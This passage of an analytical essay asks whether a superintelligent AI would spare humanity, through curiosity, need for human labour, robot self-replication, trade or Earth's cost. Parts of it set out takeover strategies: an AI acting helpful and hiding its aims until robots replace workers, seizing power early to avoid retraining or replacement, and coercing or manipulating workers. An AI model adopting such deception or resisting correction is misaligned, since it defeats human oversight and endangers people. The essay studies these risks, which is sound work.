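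Nobody has measured how much a curious machine would learn from people. That would depend on how much it already knew, and an AI able to take over the world would presumably know a great deal about people.

### Choosing what an AI is curious about

None of the three formulas mentions people. Musk needs an AI that is curious about humanity in particular, and its future above all. Developers can reward interest in a chosen question if they have the answer. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) uses the reward

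log (b_t / b_(t−1)),

where b_t is the probability that the agent gives to the correct answer after turn t, and b_(t−1) is the probability it gave one turn earlier. That works when the trainers know the answer. No trainer can score an AI's progress on where humanity will be in a thousand years.

A more promising approach is to give the AI a human sense of what is interesting. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and researchers have already used them successfully to pick out tasks that a person would find new and worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works but doubt how widely it will apply. An AI may learn nothing from something that would teach a person a lot, because the two learn differently and start from different knowledge. They allow, though, that all general intelligences may eventually come to share an idea of what is interesting. If that happened,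 Musk's plan would look better, since an AI with human tastes would at least not prefer static.

Even then, training could produce the wrong kind of curiosity, as in Alexander's example of the AI that empties the solar system. At Astral Codex Ten, he also described an AI that was curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet. It might forbid people to have children, because children would complicate what it was trying to understand. He guessed that most formal definitions of curiosity have some "superstimulus", something that people find dull but the formula rates above everything else. The television experiments had already revealed one for prediction error.

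Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test for whether an agent acts in order to learn. Such an agent should prefer the more informative of two actions that are about equally valuable for its task, and the preference should vanish when researchers turn off the curiosity reward. The test could expose an agent that only appears curious, but it could not show what an agent would investigate once it was free to choose. It would also be hard to apply to an agent that expected the information to help with its task later.

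### Curiosity as a means

An AI may explore like this without any reward for curiosity. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model to play a row of three slot machines with different, unknown odds, rewarding it only for its winnings. The odds stayed the same for 30 rounds on average, so the model could win more by trying all the machines early and then sticking with the best. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a player who knows the odds scores 1, the model scored 0.704. Thompson sampling, a standard method with exploration built in, scored 0.614.

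The model explored less when exploring was less useful. The score fell to 0.043 when the odds changed after every round, so that nothing learned in one round helped in the next, and to −0.052 when the researchers cut the model's memory to a few rounds.

Agents rewarded only for results do not always learn to explore. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that had to gather information before answering and were rewarded only for the result. Their rewards rose during training, but they did not get better at seeking information, and some got worse. The agents were bad at using what they found out, so a good question raised their reward little more than a poor one. A more capable learner would use the answers better, so it would have more reason to ask questions.

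Schmidhuber conceded that a sufficiently general learner would discover the benefits of curiosity on its own. He built curiosity in to save computing time when outside rewards are rare, which is a sensible engineering reason today but would matter much less to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compare curiosity to the determination that human chess champions need to win. A chess program wins without determination, and they expect a superintelligence to test hypotheses and learn about the world without curiosity.

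An AI with curiosity as a final goal could keep studying people for as long as it learned enough new things to justify the resources it used. An AI that gathers information only as a means to another goal would value a fact only if it could change what the AI does. Such an AI would gain nothing from watching the noisy television, and might gain little more from learning most facts about people. The AI that calculates digits of pi would have reason to find out whether people might cut off its power. It could study them for years to find out, or kill them so that it no longer needed to know.

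## How long an AI would need human workers

If everyone died tonight, AIs would soon stop running. Power stations would run out of fuel or shut down automatically, nobody would repair the power lines, and the data centres would lose power. For now, an AI could not keep running without people to do the physical work it depends on.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI takeover at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave the name "self-sufficient AI" to a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain it, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20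 percent chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), they disagree mostly about robots, repair and how much know-how exists only in workers' heads.

### What people still do

Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but they would sit unused without farmers.

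Chip plants are among the most automated factories. Hirabara reports in *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters* that they have moved towards fully automating how they handle materials since they adopted 300-millimetre wafers, the silicon discs that become chips. But technicians still do much of the routine work of inspecting and replacing parts by hand. Shim reports in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* (2026) that more than 97 percent of the logistics for those parts is not designed for robots. Industry groups asked 79 representatives of companies such as Intel and Samsung how long it would take to automate maintenance, and the average answer was 8.23 years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. The plants also need suppliers. In a podcast interview that TheZvi discussed, Musk said the limiting factor was copying ASML, the Dutch company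 that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, rather than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that runs the plants.

A solar farm can run for long stretches with nobody on site, while a nuclear station employs hundreds of people. Robots are only starting to do power station work. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) shows a humanoid at a conference in Beijing demonstrating how to inspect a power facility. Building new power supply also takes skilled workers. Theo Saville writes in *Counting Atoms* (2026) that a data centre's electrical infrastructure takes 18 to 36 months, and that the welders, pipefitters and electricians who install such equipment are already scarce.

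Driverless trucks are well established in mines but less so on public roads. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th giant driverless truck in April 2026, for a gold-mining operation in Nevada, according to CCE Online News. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks for public roads, had 30 in its fleet when Phoenix Business Journal (2026) reported the company's plan to have 200 on the road with nobody aboard by the end of the year. Aurora still sends a person when one of its trucks has a blowout, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*.

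Repair holds back all the others. Lee's examples are people who climb telephone poles to replace cables or crawl under floors to connect them. A humanoid robot could in principle do any of this, but few of those on sale do industrial work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year. Over 60 percent went into entertainment, research and producing training data, 13 percent into manufacturing and 5 percent into warehouses and logistics. About 4,000 robots therefore went to factories and warehouses, and nobody has counted how many of them do a full day's work.

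Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) puts the firm's total for the first nine months at over 38,000, with most of the latest growth in parks, shops and public places. Other counts differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 for the first half, while Tao and Zhang report over 40,000 from China alone.

Most industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor. Five million were in use in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026). At that pace the number would double every eight years.

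### Robots that build robots

Eight years is slow because people still have to build, install and maintain the robots. If machines could do all of that, growth would compound, since each new robot could help make more.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described an "industrial explosion" in three stages. AIs would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and industry could copy itself about once a year. Eventually, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

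The most detailed account of the middle stage is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. Such a robot might cost $30,000, and if it worked around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks.

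Binder used American government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other, and of the equipment each one holds. From these he calculated how fast all the industries could expand together if they put everything they made into further expansion. With a single kind of equipment, the calculation would be

growth rate = (equipment made per year − equipment worn out per year) / equipment in use.

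Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output. More factories would be of little use without workers to staff them.

The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. For steady growth at a rate r per year it is

doubling time = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r.

Suppose the starting stock is 54,000 humanoid robots. That is 16,000 from 2025, the figure in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, plus the 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Roughly 3.5 billion people in the world have jobs. Getting from 54,000 robots to 3.5 billion takes

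log₂ (3,500,000,000 / 54,000) ≈ 16 doublings.

The growth rates below come from Binder's full calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), for factories that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance. Each row adds another drag on growth to those above it.

| What the estimate allows for | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Time for 16 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 13 years |
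| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 14 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 16 years |
| Building and delivery take time | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 19 years |
| Part of the output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 35 years |

An indifferent AI would have no reason to set aside output for consumers, so the fourth row fits it better than the fifth. Even 19 years may be an overestimate. A robot that works 8,760 hours a year does the work of more than four people who each work 2,000 hours, which saves about two doublings. The early doublings could also go faster, because existing factories would make the first robots. Binder expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years of AI being able to do human work.

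An AI would need fewer than 3.5 billion robots to survive without people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. If robots replaced them one for one, ten doublings would be enough, taking the number of robots from 54,000 to 55 million. At 1.2 years per doubling, that would take twelve years.

All these estimates start from the day when robots can do every job in the chain, including repairing each other. The robots now on sale can't, so the 54,000 robots would first need better control, and perhaps better hands.

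### What could slow it down

Lee accepts that production becomes predictable once it is growing steadily, but he doubts that a robot worth mass-producing will exist soon. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would spend much of its time being repaired. Six years ago he tried a sidewalk robot that delivers food. It worked well and he expected to see it everywhere, but its maker has grown much more slowly than that.

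He also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. That would give them little reason to develop a robot that can do the last few percent. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the robots' brains rather than their bodies. If so, progress in AI would remove that obstacle.

Lee also worries about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this work because it is so profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. TSMC is building 25 plants this year instead of its usual five or six and still can't meet demand, according to bne IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip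 and packaging plants this year* (2026). That supports her point that the work is profitable, though it doesn't show that an AI could teach itself to do it.

Mines look like the hardest case for a one-year doubling time. Finding a deposit and proving it worth mining normally takes more than ten years, planning and permits nearly two more, and construction more than two. If the economy doubled every year, it would need about 16,000 times as much metal after those 14 years, before the new mine had produced anything. Binder answers that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large cost increases would barely slow growth, but this doesn't address the delay. An AI in control could ignore permits and explore everywhere at once, but it would still have to find the ore and dig down to it, so the early doublings would have to rely on existing mines, known deposits and scrap.

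Delays to other construction matter less than one might expect. In Binder's model, if buildings tie up equipment and materials for an average of two years before they become useful, the doubling time rises from about eleven months to seventeen. Oil would run short after the economy had grown roughly fourfold, and switching to solar or nuclear power would raise the doubling time to about eighteen months.

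The forum post introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, praised his work but added that it shows an industrial explosion is possible and reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because Binder assumes full automation and calculates what follows, while Lee mostly doubts the assumption. The stage of tiny self-copying machines is even more speculative. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, people rarely work out how hard a technology like that would be to build.

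But slower growth only delays the point when an AI stops needing human workers. The bottlenecks Lee describes would protect people permanently only if machines could never do some essential job, and he gives that a 10 or 20 percent chance at most.

### Some people, most people, free people

AIs can't yet run the world alone, so they need some people, but not necessarily all eight billion. Cotra guesses that they need tens of millions, which is less than 1 percent of humanity. The real number would be higher, because those workers need farmers, doctors and teachers, and because, as Lee points out, essential jobs are scattered around the world. A crucial mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody there. But neither Cotra nor Lee thinks that keeping AIs running takes everyone.

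A better argument is that an AI would want most people, at least for a time. Suppose machines can do nineteen of every twenty tasks. Binder points out that workers freed from those nineteen could move to the remaining one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of labour. An AI that wanted to grow as fast as possible would have work for nearly everyone who could do that task. Binder even expects more people to take factory jobs during the boom. But an AI content with its present output could manage with a twentieth of these workers, and the boom would end anyway once machines learned the last task. After that, people's safety would have to rest on comparative advantage or on something other than work.

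An AI could need people's labour without needing them to be free and well. Cotra describes workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. They would need no special training because the AI would supply the expertise. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, but he believes it would take tens of millions of workers, not the thousand Cotra suggested. He also hopes that people would refuse. An AI would have to keep such workers fit enough to work, and might find that contented workers sabotaged less. It would have no similar reason to look after workers' parents who were too old to work.

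### Waiting until people are unnecessary

An AI that wanted to get rid of people would do better to wait until it could manage without them. Until then it would have reason to be helpful, encourage investment in robots and hide its intentions. People could therefore infer little from its good behaviour in those years about what it would do afterwards. Cotra adds that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the AIs needed, perhaps in secret. AIs might even take over the world while they still depended on human workers.

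Waiting for robots to take over from human workers would also be risky for the AI, because its developers might discover its aims, retrain it or replace it with a newer model. An AI that expected to be switched off next year would gain nothing from a robot workforce that was ten years away, so it might seize power early and coerce the workers it still needed.

If AIs need human workers for a long time, people also have time to notice trouble and the power to respond. They can refuse to build a plant, cut off the electricity or demand proof that a system is safe before connecting it to more factories. Cotra would like researchers to track how many people could die without affecting the AIs, since a rising number would mean human bargaining power was shrinking.

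That bargaining power only helps if people act together, and individual companies profit by replacing their workers. Samsung wants unmanned chip plants by 2030. Wccftech's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* describes the plan as a way to escape the bargaining power of a union that had just won a fight over bonuses. Binder expects competition between countries to have the same effect, because any that banned the robots would fall behind those that allowed them. He also warns that governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, so people could lose much of their influence over their governments before any AI took over.

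### People as a backup

An AI might need people even after robots have taken over every ordinary job, because, as Musk has remarked, people are a proven backup for digital minds. An essay by the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody makes the same point at greater length. In its scenario, a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse knocks out the machines, and human caretakers, whose brains still work, improvise repairs.

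The essay concedes that an AI could probably design something better than the proposed human caretakers. The essay expects that the AI would keep few caretakers, if any, restrict their freedom to have children, and raise them to dread life without it. But caretakers who could solve a problem the AI had failed to foresee might also be able to decide not to switch it back on.

Spare robots would probably be a less expensive backup than human caretakers. A solar storm does most of its damage through long power lines, and a switched-off robot in a sealed metal box would be well protected from an electromagnetic pulse. At Binder's price of $30,000, a robot would cost as much as feeding one person for 27 years at $3 a day, before housing, medicine or schooling. The AI could also keep copies of itself underground or on the Moon. Human caretakers would face the disaster too, and if the failed machines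 had been growing their food, the caretakers would have to restart the power grid while going hungry.

People would be most valuable to the AI if an unforeseen fault hit every machine of its design at once, including any spare copies, because human brains would not share the fault. To get the same protection from machines, the AI would have to build some on quite different principles, which might take more resources than keeping a few thousand people. This gives the AI a reason to keep some people, though never billions, and the reason weakens as the AI learns to build more varied machines.

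### Lovelock's cool planet

James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep Earth habitable, gave a more hopeful reason in his book *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings to think thousands of times faster than people and to see people much as people see plants. He thought they would also need a cool planet. Because the Sun is slowly growing brighter, and forests and plankton help cool the Earth by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, the machines would want to keep the living world going.

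The machines would have other ways to keep cool. They could spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere, shade the planet from space or move their computers off Earth. The Sun brightens by only about 1 percent in a hundred million years, so they would have plenty of time to build a sunshade. Reflective particles would probably take fewer resources than leaving whole continents to forest, and no forest could offset the waste heat of an industry that doubled every year.

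Even if plants could cool the planet with fewer resources than any machine, Lovelock's argument would protect only the plants. People burn coal and clear forests, so if an AI kept the living world just to cool the planet, the job would be easier without people.

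## Whether trade would protect people once machines do every job better

Even if AIs no longer depended on human workers, and machines could do every job faster than people and with fewer resources, an AI might still gain by hiring people. In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both profit from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The gains come from comparative advantage, which a country has in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than the other country would. People who expect AIs to go on trading with humanity usually have Ricardo's result in mind.

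### Hot dogs and buns

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky explains the result with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, or 26 in all. Sylvania spends 30 hours on hot dogs and 20 on buns, or 50 in all.

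Sylvania is worse than Freedonia at making both hot dogs and buns, but its disadvantage is smaller for hot dogs. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Both therefore gain by trading at 2 buns per hot dog. Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
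| What it makes with trade | 60 buns, 15 hot dogs | 45 hot dogs |
| Hours with trade | 16 + 9 = 25 | 45 |

Each country still ends up with 30 of each, and both have saved time.

The theorem proves that two parties whose trade-offs differ can both do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but it does not compare trade with conquest. The example assumes that both countries survive however little they earn, that each keeps its land, and that neither can seize the other's. Suppose Freedonia is short of kitchen time rather than labour, and has robots that could cook just as fast in Sylvania's kitchens as in its own. Seizing those kitchens would give it 50 more hours, whereas trade saves it one.

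### Two conditions

Trade keeps people alive only if they can live on what it brings them and the AI would rather trade with them than rob them. Leaving aside anything an outsider might pay for their survival, the two conditions are

earnings + other income ≥ cost of staying alive

and

AI's gain from trade > value of people's resources to the AI − cost of taking them.

The first is the subsistence condition and the second is the seizure condition. The downsides of taking people's resources include the damage a fight would do and the risk of losing it.

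*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person and an AI both gain from trade, even though the AI makes both goods with far less energy. The person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If she trades the AI one video for two hamburgers, she gets twice as many hamburgers for her energy as she could make herself, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

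Now add two invented figures. The person has 100,000 joules a day to spend, and needs 15 hamburgers a day to live.

| | Hamburgers she gets | AI's daily gain |
|---|---|---|
| They leave each other alone | 10 | 0 joules |
| They trade | 20 | 100 joules |
| The AI takes her energy | 0 | 100,000 joules |

The subsistence condition holds because she would starve on her own, and trade gives her more than enough to live on. The seizure condition fails badly because the AI would gain a thousand times as much by taking her energy as by trading with her. Even if she gave her videos away, the AI would gain only 200 joules a day. If a failed robbery would lose the AI only the trade, it should try whenever its chance of success is better than one in a thousand.

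Suppose an AI would have to use 10 million joules in a fight to take a person's energy. It would make that back in about 100 days, so the fight would protect her only if the AI expected to need the energy for less time than that.

Countries rarely reason this way about each other. The essay points out that hardly any country is so far ahead of another at everything, and that a war would damage the other country's buildings and people, which hold most of what an invader might want. Neither fact would deter a superintelligence that wanted the land and sunlight.

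### The working horse

The farm census of 1920 counted about 25 million horses and mules on American farms, and fewer than 250,000 tractors. By 1960, farms had about 3 million horses and mules and more than 4 million tractors.

A horse could pull a plough as well in 1960 as in 1920, and pulling things was still its comparative advantage. But around 1920, American farmers were using about 90 million acres, roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, to grow feed for horses and mules. A farmer with a tractor could grow crops to sell on the land that had fed horses. In towns, a stable took up space that someone else would pay more for. Farmers sold many of their horses for slaughter and bred few to replace them.

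The country now has around 7 million horses, most of which people keep for riding, racing or company.

Horses had no property and no say in the matter, but people own property and will still own most of it when AIs first become better workers than they are. The more careful optimists about trade rely either on this difference or on a shortage that affects machines but not people.

### A shortage of chips

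The economist Noah Smith accepts in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that AI may one day be better than people at every conceivable task. He thinks people could still have well-paid work, because AI runs on computing power and human labour doesn't. Computing power is limited, however many chips there are, so somebody has to decide what to use it for.

In his example, a certain amount of computing power can run either an AI doctor for an appointment worth $1,000 or an AI engineer whose work is worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The AI doctor's appointment is worth five times as much, but using the computing power for medicine means giving up $2,000 of engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200.

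Smith's readers often objected that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that a society with more AI would be richer and want more from AI, so the best uses of AI would also become more valuable. That could happen, but it doesn't follow from Ricardo's theorem. If companies keep building chips until the computing power for one appointment rents for $150, a patient would rather pay $150 for an AI appointment worth $1,000 than see the human doctor for free.

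Smith says his argument has a limit, because people and AIs both need energy and land. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, most people could not afford food. He sees this as the real lesson of the horse, and wants laws to stop data centres from using too much of what people need to live. He also doubts that energy is the main limit on computing power. The cost of a chip plant has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something else must be making chips expensive.

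His account assumes that people own the AIs and that governments can restrain them, but after a takeover nobody could pass the law.

### Contracts with machines

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) addresses the seizure condition. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AIs with goals of their own the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Under present law an AI is property, and a company that finds the AI has the wrong goals can switch it off or retrain it. A capable AI therefore has reason to strike first, and people who expect this have reason to strike before it does.

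The article gives each side points for each outcome.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 points, although they could have had 3,000. A contract not to attack would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

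Small contracts are different because a court can enforce each one. People might trade an AI some computing time for a vaccine. Each completed trade gives both sides 3 points, and they can then trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than a successful attack would have brought.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that commerce discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment in Israel, people given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could not have replaced each other with machines.

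The result depends heavily on how patient the AI is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and expect that including it would only raise the number of trades required. But an AI that valued each trade 0.1 percent less than the one before would value an endless series at only 3 / 0.001, or 3,000 points, and would prefer to attack. It would prefer to trade only if the discount were below 0.06 percent per trade. Almost any AI would be that patient if trades happened every second, but few would be if they happened once a year.

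The model also treats the spoils of war as a lump sum, but captured power stations would keep producing. If they brought the AI 4 points in the time it takes to complete a trade, the total gain from trading at 3 points a time would never match the gain from attacking, and a patient AI would have more reason to attack than an impatient one. Patience makes trade more attractive only when people's work is worth more to the AI than the resources they hold.

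War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both can gain from a deal. In one of the article's examples, each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of all resources. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 percent, the AI could expect about 98 percent from fighting and people about 1 percent. They could still make peace, but people would get only 1 or 2 percent, and the AI could demand more once it was stronger.

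Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI able to win with almost no losses would have no use for the bargain. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are already that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They expect rights to help with AIs of moderate power, which could do great damage but might lose. A superintelligence that had already taken over would be much more powerful than that, so their argument is mainly about how to avoid a takeover.

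If an AI still has some reason to trade with people, whether it does so depends largely on what it is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it should hire people to look after its server racks and pay them in energy or vaccine formulas, since people can live without chips. If it is short of energy, it should take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They suggest that a more powerful AI might build fusion reactors and become short of chips again. But an AI with plenty of energy can also build more chip plants, and once it has built enough, it will be short of energy again.

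### What a worker would be worth

The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what people would earn if computers could do every job and computing power kept growing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that in the long run the wage of a worker who competes with AI is

wage = A × c.

Here c is the computing power needed to replace her in the most demanding job she can do, and A is how much one more unit of computing power adds to the economy's output. No employer would pay her more than this, because it could rent the computers instead. People may still do all of some work that the economy can grow without, such as hospitality or live performance, but only at wages below that limit.

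In Restrepo's model, wages stay above zero but stop rising with the economy. He estimates that the human brain performs up to 10^18 calculations a second, and that civilisation might eventually build computers capable of 10^54. Eight billion people would then earn less than one part in 10^26 of all income.

People could still earn more than they do today. Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. He notes that this argument fails if the zone also needs other scarce resources, such as land or energy, since it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. In that case, he says, people would gain as landowners whatever they lost in wages. That would help them only if they kept the land.

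In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin connect the model with the hope that a superintelligence would want to keep people around. The model supports that hope less than it seems to, because an AI that pays a worker exactly what it would cost to replace her doesn't profit from employing her, so it would lose nothing if she died.

In the hot-dog example, Sylvania could get at most 2.25 buns per hot dog. At that price Freedonia would gain nothing from the trade, because it could make its own hot dogs by giving up the same number of buns. Likewise, higher pay would make it easier for people to live on their earnings but give the AI less reason to keep trading with them.

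The subsistence condition could fail too. Matthew Barnett, who wrote for the research group Epoch AI, guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below what a person needs to live within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula,

output = T × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where T is the level of technology, L is labour, K is machines and buildings, W is land, and the exponents measure how much each contributes. If AIs multiply both labour and machines by m while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of m^(−c). Suppose that c is 0.1 and m is a million. Wages then fall to a quarter of what they were, unless technology becomes four times as productive.

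Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough at first. But it can't do so forever, since even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by 10^129 in 30,000 years. In the past, wages couldn't stay below what people needed to live, because workers starved and employers had to pay the rest more. If AIs can do the same work, wages can fall to what it costs to run the AIs. If a machine could do a person's job on 20 watts and energy were the scarce resource, nobody would pay the person more than 20 watts' worth, about a fifth of what a human body runs on.

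Wages might give little warning of this. In a talk published as *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek predicts that wages will probably rise until automation passes some threshold and then suddenly collapse.

Barnett says people could live on dividends, welfare or charity, so he doesn't conclude that they will starve. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and predict that most people will become vastly better off while their wages collapse. Their company, Mechanize, is in the business of automating work. They could well be right about an economy that respects property. But an AI that had taken over would pay dividends only if it chose to, and an indifferent one would have no reason to.

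### Ants, furs and farmland

Sceptics about trade with AIs often remark that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks they mistake the reason, which is that people can't communicate with ants. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning places too small for a hand, or spying, but people can't tell them what they want done or what they would give in return. People and AIs can talk to each other, so this obstacle would not stop them from trading. Grace accepts, however, that people might eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to people.

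Being able to talk to a superintelligence might not be enough for people to trade with it, though. An ant that could speak still wouldn't know what a submarine was, and people might understand a superintelligence's projects just as little. A superintelligence could also build machines to do anything a person does, whereas people can't yet build a robot as small and capable as an ant.

Ants and other weak creatures might also be able to offer peace in trade. People would gladly supply mosquitoes with cattle blood if the mosquitoes agreed to stop biting. But how much people would give depends on how hard mosquitoes are to wipe out, and new technology may soon make that easier. People could likewise offer an AI peace for as long as they could cause it trouble.

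The European conquest of the Americas is a more serious test. Yudkowsky cites it as a case where taking the land was more profitable than trade. Critics answer that Europeans and Native Americans traded intensively, in goods such as beaver furs and deerskins. Massachusetts accepted wampum (shell beads) as legal currency for a time, and colonists bought large tracts of land instead of seizing them.

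Both accounts are accurate, and much of the difference comes from what the newcomers wanted. Fur traders needed Native hunters alive and on their land, while cotton planters wanted the land without them. The Cherokee, in the American South-East, had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. In 1838 the army forced some 16,000 of them to move west, and thousands died. They had the kind of legal rights that Salib and Goldstein recommend, but the courts could not make a much stronger party honour those rights.

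### People as components

An AI that found people useful could keep them and take their work without paying for it, instead of trading with them or getting rid of them.

Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. He expected superhuman minds to still use parts with roughly human abilities, in automatic devices or in the lower-level functions of larger minds. Some of these parts might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but so single-minded that they would belong in a mental hospital today. He thought that perhaps none of them would be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing to humanity left.

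In *The Matrix* (1999), machines grow people in pods and draw power from their bodies, while a simulation of ordinary life occupies their minds. Schmidhuber was right that this would waste energy. The machines would have done better to compute with the brains. By Restrepo's estimate, a brain does at least 10^16 calculations a second, and it runs on about 20 watts, somewhat less than Schmidhuber's figure. A leading AI chip of 2023 used 700 watts to do about 10^15, so the brain does more than three hundred times as much per watt. Chips are improving quickly, and nobody knows how to run other calculations on a brain. But an AI that found a way would have a use for the brain and little use for the rest of the person's life.

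The AI would feed people in that position and probably wouldn't kill them, because it would gain more by keeping them than by using their food for something else. It would have no reason to make them happy unless unhappiness slowed their work. Chickens, unlike horses, have stayed useful to people, and there are now more than 20 billion of them, but a typical meat chicken lives for about six weeks in a crowded shed.

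## What it would cost an AI to spare Earth

An AI that found people dull and had no use for their work might still leave them alone if Earth were not worth the trouble of taking. In the MIRI essay with the hot dogs, Yudkowsky says that effective accelerationists (e/accs), who want AI to advance as fast as possible, argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences will not need Earth. Schmidhuber made a similar point when he said that space has a billion times more sunlight than Earth does.

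By most measures, an AI would give up very little by sparing Earth, but how little depends on what it is short of. Estimates based on lost sunlight differ greatly from those based on lost time.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At Earth's distance its light covers a sphere 150 million kilometres in radius, and Earth blocks a disc 6,370 kilometres in radius. In metres, Earth's share is

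π × (6.37 × 10^6)² / [4π × (1.496 × 10^11)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10,

or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Schmidhuber's figure was, if anything, too low, since the Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much light as Earth receives.

The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so Earth gets about 1.7 × 10^17. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Eight billion bodies therefore use

8 × 10^9 × 100 = 8 × 10^11 watts,

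or 800 gigawatts. That is about 5 millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth.

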